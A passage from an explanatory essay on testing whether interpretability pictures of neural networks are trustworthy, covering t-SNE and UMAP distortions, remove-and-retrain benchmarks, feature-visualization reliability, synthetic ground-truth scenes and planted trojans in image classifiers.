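The number σᵢ determines how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. The program chooses each σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then places the points on a plane, computes their similarities there with a different formula, and moves them to reduce the mismatch with the original similarities. Because σᵢ adapts to the local density, the map expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones.

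UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. Linked points then attract each other on the plane, while all points repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE in the same terms and explain that UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters more compact. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* suggests that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE, but de Bodt and colleagues warn against reading anything into the distances between clusters in either kind of map.

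### How settings create clusters

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on small datasets whose structure they knew. One was 500 random points from a bell curve in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic clusters that weren't in the data. At a perplexity of 30, the points were spread out almost evenly, which is a fair picture of points that nearly all lie in a thin shell. Anyone who adjusted the perplexity until structure appeared would have chosen the wrong map.

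They also used t-SNE to draw two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size. The points were already two-dimensional, so the distortion came from the method rather than from losing dimensions. In a third example, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this difference well, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well.

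The default settings don't solve the problem. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that strongly and weakly separated clusters can produce exactly the same maps, whatever the perplexity. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 91 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 92 and 100. The distances are now about 9.6 and 10, so the clusters are barely separate. But the added constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for pⱼ|ᵢ by the same factor, so it cancels out, and t-SNE has the same set of possible maps for both datasets.

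This property can also be useful, because independent noise in thousands of activations adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can find clusters despite the noise. But a viewer can't tell from the map how strong the clusters are, or rely on it to show outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. If one input produced completely different activations from the rest, a t-SNE map could easily fail to show it.

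### Trustworthiness

The high-dimensional points are available, so a researcher can check a map against them without a reference picture. One measure, trustworthiness, penalizes points that look like neighbours on the map but aren't:

T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours checked for each. The sum covers every point wrongly shown among another point's k nearest, and r is its true rank, so r = 4 means it is really the fourth-nearest. With six points, k = 2 and one false neighbour of true rank 4, the factor in front of the sum is 2/(6 × 2 × 5) = 1/30 and the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The score is therefore 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. A perfect map scores 1, but a large map of randomly placed points scores about 0.5 when k is small, so 0.6 is a poor result.

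A high trustworthiness score doesn't rule out false gaps. Suppose 200 points are evenly spaced along a line, and the map cuts the line in half and moves the halves far apart. Only the two points at the cut gain a false neighbour, and the true rank of each false neighbour is at most 4, so T(2) is at least 0.99995 even though the map shows two clusters where there are none. The companion measure, continuity, penalizes true neighbours that the map has separated, but it falls only to about 0.998. Trustworthiness also can't be used to identify the weak clusters in Bergam and colleagues' construction, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the neighbour ranks.

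A high trustworthiness score is even weaker evidence that the clusters matter to the network. Suppose one unit outputs either 0 or 100, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Another unit varies between 0 and 1 and determines the network's answer. A map of these activations would show two clear clusters and could score very high on trustworthiness, yet the clusters would have no effect on the answer. Finding out whether the network uses a cluster requires intervening on the network.

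De Bodt and colleagues complain more generally that nobody usually knows the best quality score that any map of a given dataset could achieve. They recommend these scores mainly for comparing methods. In their tests on four datasets, t-SNE preserved nearest neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve distances, best preserved the overall arrangement.

### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the picture

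Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, propose a different kind of test, in which the researcher makes a known change and draws the picture again. They write it as

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

where α is a change to the data, r₁ and r₂ are ways of storing the data in a computer, v is the drawing method and ω is the resulting change in the picture. If α changes nothing, ω should change nothing either, even if the computer stores the data differently. When a different way of storing the same data alters the picture, Kindlmann and Scheidegger call the failure a hallucinator. A confuser is a change in the data that the picture doesn't show. They also want important changes to look important and unimportant ones to look unimportant.

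By these definitions, the added constant in Bergam and colleagues' proof is a confuser. They also found the opposite problem, where changing the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% produced strikingly different maps. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so this could easily happen with activations.

Applying the tests to a network means deciding which changes matter to it.

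| Change | Does it matter? | Effect on a PCA, t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed for the drawing | No | None for PCA; t-SNE and UMAP may rearrange the points |
| Units listed in a different order | No | None |
| All activations multiplied by 10, outgoing weights divided by 10 | No | None, apart from the scale of the axes |
| One unit's activations multiplied by 10, its outgoing weights divided by 10 | No | All three maps may change |
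| Rotation of the activation space | Depends on the layer | None, apart from mirror images and random variation |
| Network retrained from new random weights | Depends on the claim | All three maps may change |

The fourth row is a problem for any map based on ordinary distances. Suppose three inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2) in two units. The third input is the first one's nearest neighbour. Multiplying the second unit's activations by 10 moves the third point to (0, 20), so the second input becomes the nearest. Dividing that unit's outgoing weights by 10 keeps the network's output exactly the same. A researcher should therefore have a reason for the scale of each unit, or try several scales and distrust any cluster that depends on the choice.

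Rotation is harder to classify. Many layers set each unit's negative values to zero, which gives individual units a special role that a rotation destroys. In a layer without such a step, changing the surrounding weights can often compensate for a rotation and leave the network's output the same. Rotation doesn't affect t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, so their maps can't be evidence that single units are meaningful. Rotation does change a grid that displays each channel separately, but so does reordering the channels.

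To test stability across seeds, a researcher can draw the map ten times with different seeds and count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours stay the same between runs. Fixing the seed only hides the variation. When Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to map points arranged in a knot, five runs at a perplexity of 2 produced two circles and three shapes with false breaks, while five runs at a perplexity of 50 looked identical. But agreement between runs doesn't show that a map is right, because t-SNE evens out the sizes of clusters by design and would do so on every run.

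Retrained networks should be compared by how they arrange the same inputs, because unit 5 in one network needn't correspond to unit 5 in another. If an input's neighbours are largely the same in both networks, a claim about their arrangement may hold for other networks trained on the task. It's better to compare neighbours in the full activation space than on maps. For example, if two maps of one network, drawn with different random seeds, share six of an input's ten nearest neighbours, and maps of two networks share five, most of the apparent difference between the networks may come from the drawing method.

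### The elephant in single-cell biology

The fiercest argument about these maps is in single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and each coordinate in the original data is the activity of a gene. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours there with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that share no members, was consistently above 0.7. Two sets of 30 that share 14 members have a distance of 1 − 14/46, or about 0.7, so a typical cell lost more than half its neighbours.

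Chari and Pachter also built a program called Picasso that fits cells into any outline, including an elephant. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, on two measures. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploration, because the user has to explore the quirks of the method and the data at the same time.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They measured neighbours instead. With t-SNE and UMAP, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of the same type as the cell, compared with fewer than 62% with PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP recovered over 15% but fewer than 40% of the exact nearest neighbours, while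 PCA and the elephant recovered under 5%.

The cell types in these tests came from clustering. Chari and Pachter had pointed out that common software gives the clustering algorithm and the drawing method the same neighbour graph, so agreement between the two is partly built in. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on simulated cells with known types and got the same result. This is a good answer to the claim that t-SNE maps are as arbitrary as a map shaped like an elephant. But the simulated data contained real types, so the result shows that t-SNE can reveal existing clusters, not that it avoids exaggerating weak ones.

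Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. Lause and colleagues endorse them for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers check those hypotheses in the original data. Chari and Pachter's worry is more serious for neural networks than in biology. Biologists often know some of the cell types and can tell when a map has mixed them up, but a researcher exploring a layer may have no labels to compare the clusters with.

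Chari and Pachter also fitted UMAP to real cells and then placed uniformly distributed points on the same map. The points took on a structure like that of the cells. So a researcher who wants a null picture from a randomized network has to fit a new map to that network's activations, because placing those activations on the trained network's map could make them look structured. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace misuse of these methods to the related fact that t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points they receive but don't define a map for the whole input space.

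### Current guidance and maps of language models

Irizarry's 2024 blog post, *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, still calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploratory data analysis. Criticism hasn't displaced UMAP in single-cell analysis, where *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes PCA followed by a neighbour graph and UMAP as the de facto standard.

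Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed researchers to find out why misuse persists. A common mistake is to use the maps to study relationships between clusters. For this purpose, a figure in the paper gives densMAP and UMATO as alternatives that better preserve distances between points. PCA also requires care. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more than t-SNE or UMAP, and often use projections for both exploration and confirmation in ways that risk spurious interpretations.

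A review by De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's creators, makes 20 recommendations. It advises researchers to try several methods and settings and report which ones they tried. They should leave numbers off the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots, because numbered axes make distances look measurable. They should usually cluster higher-dimensional data rather than the flat map, and they should independently test any hypothesis that comes from the map.

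The review also gives a good example of what these maps can do for language models. De Bodt and colleagues used a model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. t-SNE and UMAP produced many clusters with recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics, while PCA and multidimensional scaling produced fuzzy clouds. Anyone can check these topics by reading the paragraphs. The colours can't confirm the clusters, because a clustering algorithm assigned them from the UMAP map itself and a language model then named the groups. The colours would match the groups of points on the map even if those groups were artifacts, and de Bodt and colleagues say the coloured clusters only serve to annotate the picture.

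Maps of a sparse autoencoder's features are harder to interpret. Each dot usually represents the direction the autoencoder learned for one feature, rather than the activations for one input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, which puts them about √2 apart if each has length 1. This is close to the equal-distance case, where Bergam and colleagues could get very different maps from tiny changes. A group of dots about, say, legal language is more credible if the same features are neighbours in the full space and a retrained autoencoder has a similar group. A map of random directions would show how much clumping the method produces by itself.

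In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) look for clusters without using a flat map. Their method links any two activation vectors that are no farther apart than a threshold, counts the groups, and repeats this as the threshold rises. With points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, there are four groups below a threshold of 1, two from 1 up to 9, and one from 9 upwards. The two groups last over a wide range of thresholds, which makes them more credible than groups that appear only briefly. The program then draws how the groups merge and which labels they contain. The method can't create a gap by flattening the points onto a plane, but it still depends on distances. Multiplying one unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 could change the groups without changing what the network computes.

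## Does the picture agree with what the network does?

Clusters on a map can be real and still have no effect on the network's output. A researcher can test whether a visible pattern matters by changing the part of the input or the network where it appears and checking whether the output changes as expected. They can also compare how the network processes a picture with how it processes photographs, or plant a known answer and see whether the picture reveals it. Researchers have used such tests to rank visualization methods, but some of the rankings contradict each other.

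### Turning a pattern into a prediction

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight. Researchers can't use one to test a pattern such as "the dead ends are blue" until someone says what the colour means for the network's behaviour.

Suppose a coloured map of the maze network shows dead ends in blue and corridors in yellow, and the researcher claims that the network treats all blue positions alike. Swapping the activations of two dead ends should then rarely change the mouse's next move, while swapping those of a dead end and a corridor should change it more often. But positions of the same colour have similar activations, so the first swap also alters the activations less. A fair test compares swaps of equal size, such as two dead ends whose activations are 5 apart and a dead end and a corridor that are also 5 apart. If both swaps change the move equally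 often, the colours don't help predict a swap's effect beyond what the distance already predicts.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The output may stay the same only because another part does the same job, as with the two pathways of the XOR network. Concluding that a part is irrelevant therefore requires removing it together with its possible backups. Even a group of 20 units has 190 pairs and over a million subsets that might need testing.

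The researcher also has to replace whatever they remove with something. Setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and it may fail for that reason alone. Mini and colleagues' use of activations from another maze was therefore a good choice. Removing pixels raises the same problem, which researchers have studied much more in that setting.

### Remove and retrain

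If a saliency map is right, removing the pixels it highlights should hurt the classifier's performance more than removing others. The deletion metric tests this directly, but the classifier was not trained on photos with grey holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this mismatch in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photos from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photos with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

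Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their values in its map.
3. Replace the top 10% with the average colour of the dataset.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
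5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and compare the results with those for pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector.

The better the map, the faster accuracy should fall. On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues measured these accuracies after retraining:

| Method that chose the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
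| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

Three popular methods did worse than random removal almost everywhere, and results on photos of birds and food were similar. The last two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both make 15 noisy copies of the photo and compute a gradient for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than a single gradient.

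The popular methods fail partly because pixels are ranked from highest to lowest value. Their maps contain negative values, so this ranking puts strongly negative pixels last and leaves them in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, so that only their size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random removal.

### What ROAR measures

To show that retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which contained any signal about the label. They removed the other 12 first, the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They took this as a success for ROAR because the 12 numbers were uninformative.

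But all 16 numbers shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to subtract that noise from the four. In a simpler case, one number is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. A model that subtracts the second from the first relies on both, even though the second contains no information about the label. Removing the 12 numbers hurt the original model because it was using them, whereas a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise with the remaining four. In this example, the test without retraining describes the original model better than ROAR does, although ROAR is the better description of the data.

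Gevaert and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They think ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original classifier uses, because a retrained classifier can switch to other parts of the image. They left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason.

Redundancy causes the same problem. Suppose a bird's head and its wings each identify the species, and the classifier uses only the head. A faithful map marks the head. Once the head is removed, the new classifier learns to use the wings and its accuracy barely falls, so the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognized this problem and measured accuracy at several levels of removal, expecting it to fall sharply when the last redundant feature disappears. That helps if the map ranks the wings second, but a faithful map need not rank them second if the classifier ignores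 them.

Gevaert and colleagues note that the position and shape of the masked region may still be very informative. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a hummingbird, masking them leaves a grey hole in the shape of a hummingbird, and a new classifier can learn to recognize that shape.

### Blurry maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR gives better scores to maps that mark compact regions. They removed half the pixels from photos of birds, either as scattered dots or as one random rectangle, without using the network to choose them. Retrained classifiers reached 71% accuracy with the dots missing, but only 28% with the rectangle missing. With 90% of the pixels removed, the figures were 62% and 5%.

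They then blurred the output of nine methods, including some controls, on three datasets. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the finished map.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score while losing all information about the network. In a simplified version of their example, an image has two pixels, each on or off at random, and the label is 1 if the first pixel is on. One network relies on the first pixel, and another wrongly relies on the second. Faithful maps mark the pixel that each network uses. After that pixel is removed, a retrained network reaches 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second, an average of 75%. A procedure that always marks the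 first pixel gets 50% in both cases, which is a better ROAR score, even though its map is the same for both networks.

The blurring experiments alone don't prove that the scores are wrong. Blurring adds no information, but it may still improve a noisy map, just as averaging several readings from a noisy thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, because they contain no information about the network. A useful control would be to remove pixels according to a different photo's map, which is just as blurry but unrelated to the photo being tested. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for blurry maps. This number alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between unblurred maps.

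The bias may explain some of GradCAM's success. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper, GradCAM was among the best methods on ROAR with the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset. When Guided Backprop or Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels, accuracy held up until 70% of them were removed. According to the paper, smoothness may have given GradCAM a slight advantage over the paper's own method, which did about as well after smoothing.

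Another solution is to choose a better replacement for the missing pixels instead of retraining. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses techniques from feature visualization to search for a replacement that removes information efficiently but keeps the image close to ordinary data. This tests the original classifier, which is usually the one a researcher wants to explain. But the choice of constraints that make the replacement look natural can also affect the result.

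### Does the network process the picture like a photo?

A removal test of this kind doesn't apply to feature visualizations, because they don't mark pixels in a photo. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead. They then asked whether feature visualizations are also unreliable in ordinary networks, and what "unreliable" should mean.

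They define the word in prose and in a formula, and the two definitions describe opposite failures. In the prose version, a method is unreliable if a unit's picture can change while its behaviour on relevant data stays the same. For example, two units respond only to feathers, but one picture shows a feather and the other a donut, so a viewer sees a difference that doesn't exist. In the formula, a method m is unreliable if there are two units u and v such that

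m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

Here both pictures show a donut, but one unit responds to donuts and the other to feathers, so a viewer misses the difference between the units.

Showing the same picture for two different behaviours seems worse than showing different pictures for the same behaviour, because a viewer can't tell from the picture which behaviour to expect. Different pictures of the same behaviour can all be right. For example, a varied set of feature visualizations for a neuron that responds to fur may show a dog, a cat and a rug. They mislead only if a viewer concludes that they must come from different neurons.

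To test an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues used the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class. If the picture for the "cat" unit shows what makes real cats activate it, the network should process that picture much as it processes photos of cats. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

- two photos of the same class, such as two cats, which gives the highest similarity one could hope for
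- two photos of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, which gives a baseline for unrelated images
- a photo of a class and the feature visualization for that class

They used a rank correlation and rescaled it, which amounts to

s = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

If the correlations in a layer were 0.50 for two cat photos, 0.30 for a cat photo and an aeroplane photo, and 0.32 for a cat photo and the cat picture, s would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, s was close to 0, so the activations for a cat photo resembled those for the cat picture about as little as they resembled those for a pizza photo. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

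Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a picture may differ from photos in simple features such as edges. But earlier work had described the middle layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat.

This is strong evidence against reading a feature visualization as a typical input, but an s of 1 would be the wrong target. Photos of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which makes their activations more similar, while a picture that isolates what the "aeroplane" unit responds to might rightly leave the sky out. A value near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain this way. The comparison also can't show the path by which an image activates the unit, since similar activations may have different effects. A researcher could test this by switching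 off the middle-layer units that cat photos activate most. If the feature visualization still activates the "cat" unit and the photos no longer do, they activate it by different paths.

Passing the check wouldn't be enough either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary photo of a cat on a sofa would score about 1 without showing whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the sofa.

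### What the most activating image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a feature visualization. They assume an ideal case in which the viewer knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each, and must predict the activation for a new image. A viewer who always guesses halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. The viewer also has no guaranteed way to tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

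For example, suppose two simple units each take two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. The first computes 0.9x + 0.1y and the second computes 0.1x + 0.9y. Both units have their minimum of 0 when x and y are 0, and their maximum of 1 when x and y are 1, so their feature visualizations are identical. But when x is 1 and y is 0, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

Extra knowledge about a unit helps only if it greatly restricts how the unit can behave. Viewers can reliably predict a unit's activation if they know that it is constant, or that it is a straight-line function of a single input. If they know that the activation changes slowly enough between similar images, they can at least tell whether a new activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

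The theorem rules out a guarantee that feature visualizations will help, but they may still help in typical cases. It covers every unit consistent with the two images, and training may produce few units for which those images are misleading. Viewers also have other information, such as exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset images.

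### More natural pictures

Newer methods try to make feature visualizations more like real images. *Back to the Baseline* describes one called MaCo, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for a dataset and optimizes only how the waves line up. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) guide the optimization with statistics of the features that real images produce in the network. They also use a measure of which parts of the network are relevant to the unit, and report more understandable pictures with fewer artifacts.

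These changes address the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found, but they also make it harder to test for. If a method pushes a picture's activations towards those of real photos, a high similarity to real photos is partly built in. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) discusses a related problem, which is that methods with a learned model of natural images inevitably do well on two of its three scores. One measures how far a feature visualization is from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers, and the other, FID, compares the distribution of the pictures with that of natural images. The paper treats none of the three scores as sufficient alone. A better test would use something the method didn't optimize, such as whether an object that stands out in the picture activates the unit when it appears in new photos.

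### Planting the answer in the scene

Researchers can build a task for which they know the relevant pixels, instead of working out what a network does with natural photos. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network had to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". For each simple question, a single object contained the answer, and the network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

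They scored saliency maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that falls on the right object:

mass accuracy = total on the object / total over the whole image

For rank accuracy, they counted the object's pixels, took the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map, and measured what share of them lay on the object. Suppose the object has four pixels with values 6, 1, 1 and 0, and the only other nonzero pixel in the image has a value of 2. The mass accuracy is 8/10 = 0.8. The four highest values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and three of these are on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75.

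Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among the units that contributed, did best, with an average mass accuracy of 0.85. The results for several other methods contradict both ROAR and the randomization tests:

| Method | Randomization tests | ROAR | Mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Worse than random removal on ImageNet | 0.49 |
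| Guided Backprop | Fails | Mostly worse than random removal on ImageNet | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes if the signs count | Worse than random removal on ImageNet | 0.71 |
| GradCAM | Passes | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | 0.09 |

Arras and colleagues suspect that the other tests are unreliable because they alter the network or its training data. Their own test leaves both unchanged, which is an advantage, but their ranking has weaknesses. Samek, one of the coauthors, helped invent the winning method. The team also tried several variants of each method and reported whichever did best on the benchmark. For Integrated Gradients, starting from a black image, as its inventors did, would have reduced the mass accuracy from 0.71 to 0.27. Somebody exploring a network without a correct picture to compare with can't choose a variant this way.

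GradCAM scored very poorly partly because its maps have low resolution. It computes them on a coarse grid and enlarges them to the size of the image, so they spill over the edges of small objects. For large objects, its mass accuracy rose to 0.29 and its rank accuracy from 0.17 to 0.55. It may still be useful for finding out which of two large objects matters.

The tests also measure different things. A map can highlight the right object, as Guided Backprop's often does here, and still change little when the network's weights are randomized. Passing one test is therefore only weak evidence that a method would pass the others.

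The benchmark assumes that the network uses the object that contains the answer. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Accuracy hardly changed for the best methods, which supports the assumption. But the network could use shadows to answer questions about shape, and the answer key counts shadows as irrelevant.

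Harder questions don't have a single correct set of pixels, even in a computer-generated scene. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the cube is clearly relevant, but so are the objects next to it. Arras and colleagues made several answer keys for such questions, ranging from strict to generous, and found that the methods' ranking stayed largely the same.

The difference between the answer keys also helps in judging a single picture. For simple questions, Integrated Gradients put 97% of its total attribution on objects of some kind, but only 71% on the right one. A viewer who sees that a map neatly leaves out the background can therefore conclude only that it separates objects from background, not that it is faithful.

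### Planting a flaw in the network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted known answers in the network itself. They trained a classifier further on data with some deliberately wrong labels, which gave it 12 flaws called trojans. Each trojan causes a particular wrong answer in response to a trigger. For example, the classifier learned to label photos that contain a fork as cicadas.

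Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as the fork. The patches caused the intended mistake in 92% to 98% of test images and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the ordinary objects did so in only 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 saliency methods images that already contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to highlight the patch better than an edge detector did. The researchers then tested nine methods that create images from scratch, which don't need a photo containing the trigger. For each trojan, participants saw the ten best of 100 generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. The 1,000 participants were split into ten groups of 100, one for each method and one that saw the images from all nine.

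Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did better than that, but none helped participants pick the right trigger more than half the time. No method revealed the four styles. Participants who saw the images from all the methods did best, though the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

Feature visualizations optimized for the wrong label's output unit were among the least successful when they used the Distill article's mathematical description of the image, but among the most successful when a small network drew the image. Pictures of individual units inside the network were less useful than pictures of that output unit. Casper and colleagues think this is because networks usually recognize a trigger through many units together, and because pictures of inner units show many irrelevant features.

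Exploration is probably harder than this test, because the participants had eight options to choose from and the researchers knew which wrong label to investigate. The correct trigger was always among the options, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would see a flaw in a network that has none. A version with some unaltered networks and a "no flaw" option could.

### From planted structure to learned structure

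Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that inserting a trojan tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the wrong answer. Associations a network learns from ordinary data can be weaker, and several may interact.

It would be even better to know the network's whole computation, not just one flaw. Casper and colleagues mention reverse engineering as another possible benchmark, and cite Tracr, a 2023 tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the program counts how often each letter occurs in a text, the researcher knows which step of the count happens in which layer. Training a network to count letters wouldn't provide this knowledge, because networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, as the two pathways for XOR show. But a compiler can store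 each quantity separately, whereas a trained network may spread many features over the same units, so a picture that works for the compiled network could fail for the trained one.

The earlier test of sparse autoencoders on artificial activations has a similar limit. It revealed a failure that the reconstruction score did not reflect, but nobody knows whether the features of a real language model are like the artificial ones. The design that recovered nearly all the planted features may not work as well on a real model.

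A tool that fails to find planted structure may still find features that a network learned by itself. For example, a tool that searches for small patches is unlikely to find a planted style that covers the whole image, but it might be good at finding local features. Casper and colleagues warn against treating failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool has no value.

Researchers could learn more if they planted the same feature at several strengths. They might mislabel one in 10 photos of forks, then one in 100 and one in 1,000, and report the rate at which viewers stop noticing the fork. They could also plant features in single units in some networks and spread them over many units in others. If a visualization reveals only strong features in single units, a new network in which it shows nothing could still contain features that are weak or spread over many units.

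### Recovering a known finding

Planting an answer requires changing the data or the network. An easier option for researchers who want to study a network as it is would be a positive control, which means checking whether the new picture shows something that other methods have already established. For the maze network, the obvious choice is the representation of the cheese's position in channel 55 and the ten channels grouped with it.

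This is weaker than a planted answer for three reasons. The earlier finding may be incomplete, as it was in the maze network. Known findings are also a biased sample, because earlier methods could detect them, while a new method is most valuable for finding what those methods missed. And a researcher who knows where the cheese is can easily adjust the colours until it appears.

A simple way to solve the last problem is to have a program colour the 11 cheese channels by a fixed rule in 50 new mazes, with the cheese in a different place each time. People who haven't seen the mazes would mark where they think the cheese is. A mark would count as correct if it is on the cheese or one of the eight positions around it. The layer has 16 × 16 = 256 positions, so random guessing would succeed about 3.5% of the time, or in about two of the 50 mazes. The same people could also see maps of 11 channels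 drawn at random from the other 117. If they do equally well with those, the cheese is visible throughout the layer and the 11 channels aren't special.

The researcher would then repeat the test with all 128 channels. If people find the cheese in 45 mazes with the 11 channels but in only three with all 128, the full map hides a feature that affects the mouse's behaviour. Trim's failure to see the cheese in such a map would not show whether the network stores the cheese's position.

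## Do viewers predict the network better after seeing the picture?

A map that shows the cheese accurately is of little use if viewers can't find the cheese in it. Researchers can test what people learn from a picture by asking them to predict what the network will do in new cases. In the main experiments of this kind, feature visualizations helped people predict which photos would activate a unit, but exemplars, which take far less work to produce, helped about as much or more. Both helped much less when the photos produced less extreme activations.

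### How the prediction task works

The score is the difference between two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't see the picture because people can work out some of the answers from the test alone. Suppose people choose between two options and are right 75% of the time after seeing a picture, which is 25 points better than guessing. If people who haven't seen the picture are right 65% of the time, the picture improved accuracy by only 10 points.

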